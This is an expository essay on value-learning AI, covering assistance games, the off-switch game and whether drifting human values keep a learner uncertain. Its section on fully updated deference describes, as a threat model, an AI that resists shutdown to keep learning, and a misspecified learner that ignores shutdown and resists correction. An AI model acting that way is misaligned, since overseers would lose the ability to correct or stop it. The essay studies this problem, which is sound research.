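# Whether changing human values keep an AI value learner from ever converging

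## Value learners, the off switch and the problem of a learner that has finished learning

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which designers give a system the job of serving whatever people value, leave it uncertain about what that is, and let it learn from what people do and say. Its best-known proponent is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who contrasts it with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers specify an objective and build a machine that pursues it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that the standard model is a mistake because nobody can write down human objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as board games, and a capable machine with a faulty objective may act early to keep people from interfering with it.

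A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to check with them before acting and to stop when they object. Critics answer that this reason lasts only as long as the uncertainty, which a machine good at learning will eventually lose. One reply is that human values keep changing, so the machine always has more to learn. Both the objection and the reply depend on the details of a few small mathematical models.

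### How a value learner works

A value learner is an AI that starts uncertain about what people value, treats their behaviour and answers as evidence, and acts on its best estimate. Its target is whatever it is trying to estimate and serve, which might be what a person values now, what she will value in ten years, or what she would value after long and careful thought.

Suppose an AI assistant, Rob, books travel for Alice. Rob starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis about Alice's values before he sees any evidence. In this example, the prior is 50 percent that she cares mostly about price and 50 percent that she cares mostly about comfort. Rob then sees her choose a cheap seat for a long train journey. Suppose price-minded people choose that seat 80 percent of the time and comfort-minded people 20 percent of the time. To apply Bayes' rule, Rob multiplies each prior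 probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives a revised probability, called the posterior, of 80 percent that Alice cares mostly about price. Rob now picks the booking with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its posterior probability. The posterior serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

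The 80 and the 20 in this example are assumptions about how values show up in behaviour, not something Rob learned by watching Alice. A value learner needs some such assumptions, because Rob can learn nothing from a choice of train seat without a view on who chooses which seat.

Value learners of this kind are idealised designs, not descriptions of today's deployed models. Developers train those models by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to improve its scores, and nothing in the network is obviously a prior over human values or a rule for maximising expected utility.

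### Assistance games

The standard formal setting is the assistance game, a model in which a human and an AI share a reward function that only the human knows. It was formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out someone's goals from their actions. In the version that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses, a human and a robot take turns acting in a shared environment. The reward function contains a quantity, θ, that represents the human's objective. The human observes θ, but the robot has only a prior over it, which both players know. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

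The robot revises its beliefs about θ after each human action, and the size of the revision depends on the human's whole strategy. An action is informative to the extent that the human would have acted differently if her values were different. This gives her a reason to consider what the robot will infer from her actions. People in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning have no such reason because they are unaware of any observer.

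Russell gives a small example of this in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published. The human values paperclips at 0.49 each and staples at 0.51 each, and the robot starts with no idea of the ratio. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes ninety paperclips, ninety staples, or fifty of each. If the human were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But in the game, two staples would lead the robot to conclude that she much prefers staples, and it would make ninety of them, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes fifty of each, for a total of 51.00. Her best strategy is therefore to give up 0.02 on her own move to teach the robot her preferences.

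### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the assistance game to a single decision about control. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human can judge whether U is positive or negative, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot can act without consulting her, which in the model includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, for a value of zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it, for a value of U, or switch the robot off, for a value of zero.

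Suppose the human is rational in the narrow sense that she allows the action exactly when U is not negative. Then Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that proposing is never worse for the robot than the better of its other options, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The veto removes the bad outcomes and leaves the good ones. The robot's gain from proposing is the smaller of two quantities:

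- the expected benefit that it would forgo by switching itself off: Pr(U > 0) × the average of U when U is positive
- the expected harm that it would do by acting regardless: Pr(U < 0) × the average size of U when U is negative

The result depends on a link between the human's decision and U. If the off switch cut the power at random, the robot would learn nothing about the action from a shutdown and would gain nothing by allowing one.

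Russell's own illustration, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, is a hotel booking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through it with two sets of numbers. Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice but does not know how much she would like it. At first, Rob's distribution for the value of the booking is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel first, Alice will approve with probability 0.6. The value averages 30 when she approves and is 0 when she refuses, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

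If Rob is more confident, with a uniform distribution between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40. Alice approves with probability 0.9, and the average value when she approves is 45, so proposing is worth 40.5. Proposing is still better, but by half a point instead of eight. The last row of the table adds the limiting case, in which Rob is certain that Alice would like the hotel to some degree.

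| Rob's range for the value of the hotel | Chance that Alice approves | Book outright | Propose first | Gain from proposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In these examples, Alice loses nothing when Rob makes a proposal. Suppose instead that she loses one point each time he asks, because the question interrupts her work. Rob should then ask in the first case and book without asking in the second, even though there is still a one in ten chance that she would hate the hotel. A value learner can stop asking well before it is certain. The useful notion is convergence, the point at which further evidence no longer changes the learner's estimate enough to alter what it does.

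The off-switch result rests on a theorem about the value of information, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, which holds that free information never lowers expected utility. An agent that receives information before choosing can always ignore it and make the same choice, so it can expect to do at least as well, and strictly better if some possible answer would have changed its choice. The proof requires that the agent maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. The information must also be free in a strong sense, which includes leaving the agent's options and utility function unchanged. Neth remarks that a proposal from Rob might change what Alice wants, but sets that possibility aside. An analysis of changing values has to include it.

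Proposing the hotel is a way of both asking and deferring. Asking means getting evidence about values from people by question, proposal or observation. Deferring means letting a person's decision stand, including a decision to switch the AI off. In the off-switch game the two always go together, but one can happen without the other when people make mistakes or give misleading answers.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) still lists cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as one standard solution to the problem of building an agent that lets people turn it off. An agent built this way is meant to allow shutdown because it treats a human's attempt to interfere as a credible signal of her preferences.

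### The argument from fully updated deference

The main objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and goes by the name of fully updated deference. An AI that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned, or expects to learn, all it can. Scott Alexander set out the argument, along with an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about it, in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded.)

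The argument starts from the premise that the off-switch result is correct. In a simple example, an AI has three hypotheses about what people value, each with probability one third, and no single outcome scores well on more than one of them. People know which hypothesis is right and, left to themselves, would achieve 80 percent of the best possible result by its standard. If the AI bets on one hypothesis, it can expect about a third of the best possible result. If it lets people switch it off, it can expect 80 percent, so it should let them.

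This comparison leaves out an option. The AI could refuse to be shut down, watch people until it knew which hypothesis was right, and then pursue that one itself. If the AI is a better planner than people are, this might be worth 99 percent of the best possible result, which is better than shutdown. In the conference version of *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say an important limitation of their model is that the human's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If other sources are available, they write, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

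Building an AI that believes it cannot learn much from watching people would probably not close the gap. The AI has reason to defer to people only if their behaviour tracks the right hypothesis, since otherwise it has no grounds for expecting good results when they take over. But if their behaviour does track it, the AI can learn from watching them. People might act in ways that serve all the remaining hypotheses fairly well, so that watching them would not show which is right. The AI could then probably find an action that serves all the hypotheses even better, and it would again have no need of people.

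A learner that maximises expected utility averages over uncertainty that no evidence could ever settle. Suppose that, in the hotel example with a range of −40 to 60, Alice is unreachable and Rob can never find out more. Rob will treat the hotel as worth exactly 10 and book it. Rob is still unsure, but its uncertainty no longer affects what it does. Russell accepts this in *If We Succeed*, where he writes that one can average unresolvable uncertainty out of any decision problem, leaving a problem with a definite objective, but that this step is invalid when more evidence can still arrive. His case for value learning rests on that exception, and the objection is that the exception eventually stops applying. In the 2022 exchange, Yudkowsky said that learning ends when the AI no longer expects to gather evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty.

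The problem can arise before the AI has finished learning. A capable planner can foresee that it will one day have all the evidence it can get. It does not yet know which hypothesis the evidence will favor, but it can already compare accepting shutdown now with staying on, finishing learning and then acting. If the second plan has the higher expected value, the AI has a reason to resist shutdown today, while it is still quite unsure what people want. If it can also predict what it will conclude, the case is even more direct, because a consistent Bayesian who is certain it will believe something tomorrow already believes it today.

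Russell replied that "stay running and keep observing" is itself an action that people might object to, because the AI could be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is certain that people will allow it to go on observing, the off-switch result applies to that action too, and the AI should propose it and accept a refusal. This answer is correct within the model, where the human's veto is always right. It is weaker for an AI that expects people to veto things by mistake, as an AI that has learned a great deal about people will. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that a robot that is certain of the human's values finds deferring optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

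### When the starting assumptions are wrong

If the learner has reached the right answer, it may not matter much that it has stopped asking. An AI that knew exactly what people value and acted on it would seldom do anything they wanted to stop, except when they knew some fact about the world that it had missed. The argument from fully updated deference is alarming because the learner may stop at a wrong answer.

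A misspecified learner is one whose starting assumptions rule out the truth, so that more evidence can make it confident and wrong. This can happen when its prior gives the truth zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a hypothesis that the designers left out stays at zero however much evidence arrives. The learner will instead settle on whichever remaining hypothesis fits best. Alexander gives a comic example. The designers have partly succeeded, and their AI does want to satisfy human preferences, but its prior covers only which colour of paperclip people would like the universe to consist of. When they rush to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour. They answer "red", which resolves the only thing it was uncertain about.

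The other route involves the assumptions that link behaviour to values. Russell notes that a machine that assumes people play chess perfectly would conclude, on watching someone lose, that she wanted to lose. More evidence can make this error worse. In an invented example, a learner starts out 99 percent sure that a beginner wants to win. It assumes that people lose one game in ten if they want to win and nine in ten if they want to lose. The beginner does want to win, but she plays badly and loses eight of her first ten games. Each loss makes the odds that she wants to lose nine times higher, and each win divides them by nine. After ten games the odds have risen by a factor of about 531,000. The learner is now more than 99.9 percent sure that she wants to lose, and it will grow surer if she keeps losing at this rate.

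Russell's guard against misspecification, which *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* quotes from his 2019 book, is to give every logically possible preference some probability, however small. This solves the paperclip example but doesn't help with the chess player, whose true preference started with a probability of 99 percent. The forum post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* makes the general point that learning ends badly from almost any prior if the rule connecting behaviour to preferences is false. It is also unclear what a complete list of possible preferences would contain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats it as unrealistic to suppose that any single precise utility function describes a person, since she may have no settled preference between some pairs of options.

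Misspecification can also weaken a learner's incentive to accept shutdown, which was supposed to protect people from such errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of reward functions that the AI considers removes its reason to follow a shutdown command. The scenarios show that this can happen, but not how often it would. People most need the off switch when the learner's model is wrong, yet a learner with a wrong model may learn nothing from their attempt to use it. It would also resist an attempt to repair its prior, because the repair makes things worse when judged by the existing prior.

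Russell and Yudkowsky disagree here about less than it seems. Russell accepts that an AI with a fixed and known objective will not want people to switch it off. But he doubts that a sensibly built learner would end up certain of something terrible, and he thinks a small error would be tolerable. If the learner's final estimate gave people 99.9 percent of the value that the true one would, that would probably still be far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky expects that for any learning rule anyone can currently state, the final estimate will be far from true human values, and that optimising it hard would destroy nearly everything people care about. Neither can cite measurements, because nobody has built such a learner at that level of capability. Alexander described the crux as whether the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people value, which seems right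 to me.

Both sides of that exchange describe a learner that gathers evidence until no more is worth having and is left with a final estimate. In a standard assistance game, θ is set at the start of play and never changes, so every observation is evidence about the same fact. In the off-switch game, the value of the action is a single fixed number. Human values may not be fixed in this way. Russell writes that human preferences seem to change over time as a result of experience, and he asks whether a machine ought to serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035. If human values keep changing, can a learner ever finish learning them?

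## What changes when a person's values change

People may say that a person's values have changed when she wants lunch at noon but not at two, gives up a hobby, has a child or loses her faith. Here the learner's target means what a person values at present, which keeps the cases comparable. That target changes in some of the cases, but in others it stays the same and the learner's description of it was too simple.

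### Changes that leave the target in place

A new circumstance can change what someone wants while her values stay the same. Alice wants a meal when she is hungry but not when she is full. Let h be 1 when she is hungry and 0 when she is full, and let θ be what a meal is worth to her when she is hungry, say 10 points. Serving her a meal is then worth θ × h, which is 10 at noon and 0 after lunch. If Rob recorded only that Alice values a meal at 10, it would have to correct itself every afternoon. Including h in the description avoids this because θ stays the same whether or not she is hungry.

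A new fact can reverse a choice in a similar way. The blog post *Choosing for changing selves I* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella, which depends on how likely rain is and on how much one values staying dry and walking unencumbered. Suppose staying dry is worth 10 points to Alice and walking unencumbered is worth 2. If the chance of rain is p, taking the umbrella is better by 10p − 2 points, which is −1 when the chance is 10 percent and +4 when it is 60 percent. A forecast that raises the chance from 10 to 60 percent reverses her choice without changing how much she values either one.

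People also discover what they wanted all along. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard (2018) discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, worked with computers in Silicon Valley, took an MBA and joined a Wall Street bank. Then he quit and went to clown school. Callard notes how little he had to learn, since he only had to act on a wish he already had. A learner that inferred his values from his career would probably have concluded that he wanted money. His resignation would then have looked like a change in his values, when in fact the learner's estimate had been wrong from the start.

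Sometimes a person cannot know her own taste in advance. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) uses the example of durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. Other people's reports won't tell Alice whether she will like it. If she tries durian and loves it, it is natural to say she would have loved it last year too. This breaks an assumption of the standard assistance game, in which the human observes θ. Alice's taste is still a fixed fact, but she cannot tell Rob something she doesn't know, so he can learn it only as fast as she has the relevant experiences.

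### How a fixed reward can absorb a changing want

The hunger example made the reward depend on the person's state, meaning the facts about her situation that affect what she wants. Two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong, discussed how far this approach can go.

In a comment on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Shah explains what the fixed θ of an assistance game rules out. The human may want heroin without knowing it in one episode (one complete run of the game) and not want it in another. But she cannot begin an episode not wanting heroin and come to want it later in that episode.

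This constancy protects the human because it stops Rob from rigging the learning process towards an answer that is easy to satisfy. A Bayesian learner's present estimate must equal the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If Rob thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Alice wants something, no action by Rob can raise that figure on average. Shah accepts that real people's wants may change within an episode. The learner's strategy would then no longer be the best one, and he says it is unclear what the learner would do.

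Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* with the counterexample of hunger. People want food and then stop wanting it within a single episode, yet one unambiguous reward function covers both. He concludes that calling a reward "fixed" conveys little. The same applies to acquired tastes. Suppose strawberries make someone feel sick, but she would come to love them if she tried them a few times. A fixed function can give strawberries a low value before those first tries and a high value afterwards. It can do the same for heroin, so the form of the function does not distinguish the two cases, although nearly everyone would want an AI to treat them differently. Shah answered that his point about rigging was narrower, and he agreed that a complicated enough reward function can represent any behaviour.

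Both of them seem to be right, and together their points show that the state trick is partly bookkeeping. In the extreme case, Rob could include "whatever Alice values at the moment" in her state. The rule "give Alice what she values at the moment" would then hold for her whole life, but it would contain no information about her. Rob would have to learn everything from the state, which is the same work as tracking her changing values. The trick helps only when Rob can observe the state separately, such as whether Alice has eaten, and can learn from past cases what she wants in each state. Hunger meets both conditions, but many other changes do not.

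### Changes that move the target

Some values fade for no reason. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, recalls intense childhood desires to play in sandboxes and, a little later, to drive fast cars. Those desires went and others came, though he did nothing to cause the change. A fixed function could make sandboxes valuable up to a certain age, but someone would have to specify when a particular child's desire will end and what will replace it. Usually nobody knows this until it has happened, so it is simpler to say that the learner's target moved.

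Whether reflection moves a value learner's target depends on how the target is defined. Suppose a woman who cares about her appearance realises that this gets in the way of her independence, which matters more to her. Callard points out that she has so far only judged what she ought to value, and may go on caring about her appearance for years. If she does eventually change, a learner that targets her present values has a new target. But the change followed from a ranking she already had, and someone who knew the ranking could have worked it out. If the target were what she would value after thinking things through, it would not have moved.

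In other cases, a person's existing commitments do not determine where reflection will lead. Callard takes up Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the resistance. Suppose he is equally committed to both and decides to devote his life to his mother. His earlier commitments allowed either choice, so a learner with a perfect record of them could not have inferred which he would make. After the decision, his mother has a claim on him that she did not have before. Such decisions can change the values a learner is trying to learn, even when the person reasons perfectly.

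An experience can also change what a person cares about. Paul defines a transformative experience as one that both teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changes her core preferences. Paul's opening example is a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and recommend it, but they are judging with the preferences of vampires. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

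These two parts of Paul's definition have different consequences for a learner. Finding out what parenthood is like is a discovery, like tasting durian. Coming to organise one's life around a particular child moves the learner's target, since the parent had no preferences about her before she existed. Several philosophers doubt the first part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what being a parent is like. This objection is about what a person can know beforehand, so it doesn't challenge the claim that parents end up with different priorities.

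Paul's cases are mostly things that happen to people after a single choice. Callard is interested in people who work for years to acquire a value, a process she calls aspiration. In one example, a student takes a music class because she wants to appreciate music for its own sake. She can't say what she expects to find in it, and for now she has to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony. Callard's earlier paper *Proleptic Reasons* argues that learning to value something in this way cannot be analysed as satisfying the values one already has.

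Katsafanas disagrees, citing his own experience with running. He used to hate it, but he kept going because he liked being outside, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. Running became easier, he noticed pleasures in it that he had missed, and eventually he loved running itself. He thinks ordinary desires explain every step. This is a good objection to Callard's claim that aspiration requires a special kind of reason, but he does not deny that his values changed. He came to value running for its own sake after once detesting it, so a learner that had correctly recorded his dislike would have needed to update its record.

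The last case is generational replacement, which can change what a population values without anyone changing her mind. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 200 die over ten years and 200 young people come of age. Of those who die, 30 percent wanted to turn the old quarry into a nature reserve, while 80 percent of the newcomers want this. Support rises by 100 people, or ten percentage points, although the surviving residents' views are the same as before. This makes no difference to a learner that serves a single person, but if a learner serves the town, the values it must learn have changed, and no reflection or experience connects the old values to the new ones.

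### The claim that terminal values do not change

Some people in AI alignment deny that anyone's real values change in this way. They distinguish terminal values, which a person holds for their own sake, from instrumental values, which she holds as means to something else, and they think only instrumental values change. If someone's opinions about how to organise society shift over the years, they would say that she never had a terminal value about society. Instead, she had a higher-order value about how such opinions ought to change, for example that they should follow evidence and argument, and this value stayed the same while it governed the others. They can grant that people are confused and that their values drift, but they say a learner should look for the values people would not want to lose.

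If Alice cares about animals for their own sake, she will do less for them if she stops caring, which she now counts as a loss. An agent with terminal values therefore has a reason to protect them from change.

A dilemma that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson also supports the view. Suppose Alice values her health and comes to value exercise because health requires it. She has drawn a consequence from a value she already had. Now suppose she had hated exercise. Learning that health requires it would not explain why she took up exercise instead of giving up on health. If some other value or the strength of her wish for health determined her choice, nothing fundamental changed. If nothing determined it, the choice was arbitrary. So a new value either follows from the old ones and is not really new, or does not follow from them and is not the person's own doing.

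Callard treats this as a puzzle about whether people can create themselves, and she answers that an aspirant takes guidance from the person she is trying to become. A value learner does not need to solve this puzzle. If Alice acquires a value by accident or on a whim, she may not deserve credit for it, but Rob's old estimate of her values is still out of date. The dilemma shows at most that people do not bring about the deepest changes in their values themselves, and those changes can still occur.

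Another problem with the idea of fixed terminal values is that some higher value will always have stayed the same if it is described abstractly enough. The runner and the music student both liked pleasure before and after they changed. But knowing that the student wants pleasure does not help predict whether she will end up loving Bach or jazz, and it will not help Rob book a hotel. Nearly everything the learner needs to know is still in the values that change.

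The second problem is that people revise their higher-order values too. Callard observes that someone who asks whether her values fit together is also examining her views about what to value. She compares this to Neurath's boat, which sailors must rebuild at sea with the planks they have because they can never bring it into dock. The boat doesn't have to keep its shape, and a rowboat could gradually become a trireme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a story by Derek Parfit in which a person foresees such a change. A young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune tells his wife to regard him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. Keeping those ideals is one of his higher-order values, and he gives the instruction because he fears that the rich man he becomes will have lost that value as well.

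### A religious conversion

Religious conversion is a good test of the claim that terminal values stay fixed, because believers and their critics both describe it as a change in what a person lives for. The claim fits Saul's conversion best. In the New Testament, Saul persecutes Christians until an encounter on the road to Damascus turns him into the Apostle Paul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a change in who he is, and it altered his whole life. But Saul was trying to serve God before and after. One can describe his conversion as learning a fact, that Jesus came from God, which reversed his view of what serving God required. On that description, his terminal value stayed the same and only his instrumental values changed, as in the umbrella example.

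An atheist's conversion is harder to explain as the discovery of a value she already had. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious Conversion, Transformative Experience, and Disagreement*, begins with two atheist philosophers, Miguel and Catherine, who know the arguments about God and agree that those against are stronger. Suppose that Catherine converts. Believing that God exists will not lead her to worship unless she also has some value that makes worship the right response. Perhaps she always had one without knowing it. One way to check is to ask whether other friends or another crisis would have made her a Buddhist or left her an atheist. If so, her earlier values did not already determine the result.

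A constant wish for her own happiness would not explain the conversion either. Pascal's wager presents belief as a bet on infinite happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Chan replies that the believer's happiness does not benefit the unbeliever who is deciding, because faith would make her a different person in the sense that matters for self-interest.

Catherine's higher-order values may also have changed. As an atheist, she changed her mind by weighing arguments. As a believer, she may also give authority to scripture, prayer and the teaching of a church when she revises her views. De Cruz says it is hard for a convert to assess whether she is in a better position to judge than she was before, and argues, drawing on Augustine, that reasoned argument should play a crucial role in that assessment, both for the convert and for her former peers. If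 Catherine accepts this, at least one of her higher-order values has survived, which gives the defender of fixed values limited support. But respect for argument is compatible with both atheism and faith, so a learner that had identified only this value could not predict whether she would want to go to church.

### Which changes bear on convergence

Convergence concerns the learner's estimate of what a person values. Rob may have finished learning Alice's values and still need to check every day whether she is hungry, just as it checks the weather. The table shows how each kind of change affects a learner whose estimate was correct and complete given the evidence it had at the time.

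| Kind of change | Example | Effect on the learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New circumstance | Hunger | None, once the estimate includes the person's state |
| New fact about means | A forecast of rain | None |
| Discovery | Tasting durian | Fills a gap, and the answer then stands |
| Drift without reasons | Losing interest in sandboxes | Makes part of it out of date |
| Reflection that draws out consequences | Caring less about appearance for the sake of independence | Makes part of it out of date, though the learner could have worked out the result |
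| Reflection that settles a tie | Choosing one's mother over the resistance | Adds something that was not there to learn |
| Transformative experience or aspiration | Having a child, learning to love music | Makes part of it out of date and may add new values |
| Replacement of generations | Young voters and the quarry | None for one person, but the estimate for a population goes out of date |

Only the last five rows can support the argument that changing values keep a learner from ever finishing. Much of what people ordinarily call a change of mind belongs in the first three, and a learner could handle it with a fixed target and a good enough description of that target. Even a defender of fixed terminal values should expect the other rows to matter in practice. For example, if Catherine's deepest value is to follow the best reasons, a learner could be certain of that and later find that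 its picture of her life was wrong.

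## The case that a moving target keeps the learner asking

If Alice's values go on changing all her life, Rob's estimate of them will keep going out of date, and Rob may always gain something by consulting her. Set out in steps, this reply to the argument from fully updated deference has four premises:

1. A person's values keep changing in ways that move the learner's target.
2. Part of each change is unforeseeable, meaning that the learner could not have predicted it from what it knew just before.
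3. The person's answers, choices and vetoes carry news of the change.
4. The news would sometimes alter what the learner does, and the improvement would be worth more than the cost of asking.

As long as all four hold, the learner does not converge, and there will always be some later occasion when asking is its best option.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If Alice's values stopped changing, Rob would eventually learn them. If Rob could foresee the changes, it could update its estimate at the right times without asking, as people add a year to a friend's age on her birthday. If her answers gave Rob no new information, it would stay uncertain but gain nothing by asking, so it would book based on its average estimate, as it does when it can't reach Alice. And if no answer would change a booking, Rob would not need to ask.

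### Who makes the argument

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the four steps are reconstructed from parts that appear separately. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* comes closest. It says that human preferences change over time and that machines should consult people about them, but it does not derive the second claim from the first. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates his three principles for such machines: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The word "initially" leaves open how long the uncertainty lasts.

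Later in the same essay, Russell lists changing preferences among the open problems. He asks how a machine should decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and how designers can make sure it has no incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. He treats change as a difficulty for his approach, not as a reason for the machine to keep asking. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his broader view that AI systems will be safe because they are unsure what people want and have to turn to people to find out. The problem of fully updated deference is a direct objection to that view unless something renews the uncertainty.

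*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of assistants that act on their own initiative, argues that an assistant should remain uncertain about the condition and preferences of the person it serves, and should preserve that person's means of correcting, redirecting or stopping it. This is a design requirement, and it does not explain why a learner with plenty of evidence would still be uncertain.

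Designers could meet the demand by making the learner less confident than its evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful. *The Off-Switch Game* includes a simulation in which the robot first gets a noisy signal of what the human wants. The more uncertain the designers make the robot, the stronger its incentive to wait for the human's decision. But the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty is exactly what correct Bayesian updating would give, and added uncertainty reduces that value. The loss is larger when the robot has more options to choose from.

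If human values really kept changing, this conflict would disappear, because a learner that tracked them correctly would have good reason to be uncertain. The argument's main attraction is that the learner would keep asking because its beliefs were accurate.

### A target that takes random steps

How much uncertainty remains depends on how fast the target moves and how accurate the answers are. Let θ be what a weekend trip to the coast is worth to Alice this month, in points. Each month θ takes a random step, as likely to be up as down, with variance q. Variance is the average squared size of a deviation, so a variance of 4 means deviations are typically about 2. Alice then tells Rob how much she would like a trip. Her answer equals θ plus an error with variance r, since she may be tired or word it badly.

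Suppose first that q is zero, so that θ never moves. If Rob starts knowing nothing about θ, the variance of its estimate after n answers is r/n, which approaches zero as n grows. With r = 4, the variance is 4 after one answer, 0.4 after ten and 0.04 after a hundred.

If θ does move, two things happen each month. The step adds q to Rob's variance. The answer then shrinks the variance from v to vr/(v + r). These effects eventually balance, and Rob's variance just after an answer settles at a value P that satisfies

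P = (P + q)r / (P + q + r).

Multiplying out gives P² + qP − qr = 0, whose positive solution is

P = (−q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2.

With q = 1 and r = 4, P is about 1.56. Just before the next answer, after another step, the variance is 2.56.

| Answers so far | Rob's variance if θ is fixed | Rob's variance if θ moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.56 |
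| 100 | 0.04 | 1.56 |

When the target moves, Rob is no better informed after a hundred answers than after ten. It knows the target about as well as it would know a fixed one after two and a half answers. Once the variance has settled, each new estimate is 39 percent the latest answer and 61 percent the previous estimate, so the last five answers make up about 92 percent of the current estimate. This updating rule is called the Kalman filter, and engineers also use it to track aircraft by radar.

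Slower drift leaves less uncertainty, but it always leaves some. If Alice's typical monthly step were a hundredth as large, q would be 0.0001 and P would be about 0.02, the same as after two hundred answers about a fixed target. When q is much smaller than r, P is close to √(qr).

Only the unpredictable part of the drift adds to q. If Rob knew that Alice's liking for the coast would rise by half a point a month, it could add half a point to its estimate each month, and the estimate's variance would not grow.

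The variance has a minimum even when the target's steps are not random. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, studies a learner following a target that can take any path, as long as the squares of the target's steps add up to at most W. The learner's error has three sources: a poor starting estimate, noise in the observations, and lag behind the target. A learner that moves further towards each new observation lags less but picks up more noise.

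With the best compromise between the two, the total squared error over T periods grows like T^(2/3) × W^(1/3). For the simple case of a single number observed with bell-curve noise, Khodadadian proves that no method can do better by more than a constant factor when the drift is moderate compared with the noise. That includes methods that see all the later observations before making their estimates. If the steps stay the same size, W and the total error both grow in proportion to T, so the error per period never shrinks.

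Khodadadian also covers observation errors that persist, as when Alice is gloomy for three months and underrates everything Rob mentions. If successive errors have a correlation of one half, the unavoidable error in the formula roughly doubles, because several answers given in the same mood give Rob less information than the same number of independent ones.

### Which choices are worth asking about

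Uncertainty gives Rob a reason to ask only if an answer could change what it does. Suppose Rob must decide on a trip before this month's answer arrives, so its belief about the trip's value is a bell curve with variance 2.56. As in the off-switch game, Rob can book the trip, drop it, or propose it and let Alice decide. Assume Alice allows the trip exactly when she would like it this month.

If Rob expects the trip to be worth 2 points, it estimates about a 10.6 percent chance that she would dislike it, and in those cases the trip would be worth −0.77 on average. A veto avoids that harm, so proposing gains 0.106 × 0.77, or about 0.08. If Rob expects the trip to be worth 8 points, the chance that she would dislike it is about three in ten million. The average harm in those cases would be 0.3, so proposing gains about one ten-millionth of a point. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that, for bell-curve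 beliefs in general, the gain rises with the variance of the robot's belief and falls as the action's expected value moves away from zero in either direction.

Now suppose each proposal reduces the payoff by 0.01. Rob should propose a trip if its expected value is between about −3.4 and 3.4, book it without asking if the value is higher, and drop the idea without mentioning it if the value is lower. So Rob should propose the trip with an expected value of 2 and book the one with an expected value of 8.

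With a moving target, these lines stay where they are, so Rob has a band of questions worth asking after any number of answers. If θ were fixed, a trip with an expected value of 2 would stop being worth proposing after the fourth answer. After a hundred answers, only trips with expected values between about −0.25 and 0.25 would be worth a question, and after about 6,400 none would be. If the target drifted as slowly as in the example with q = 0.0001, the band would shrink to about 0.15 on either side of zero, but it would not close.

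So Rob keeps asking about close calls forever, but it doesn't ask about choices it thinks are clear. The argument therefore supports less than it seems to, because mistakes on close calls harm Alice least. The worry in the argument from fully updated deference is about mistakes a learner makes confidently.

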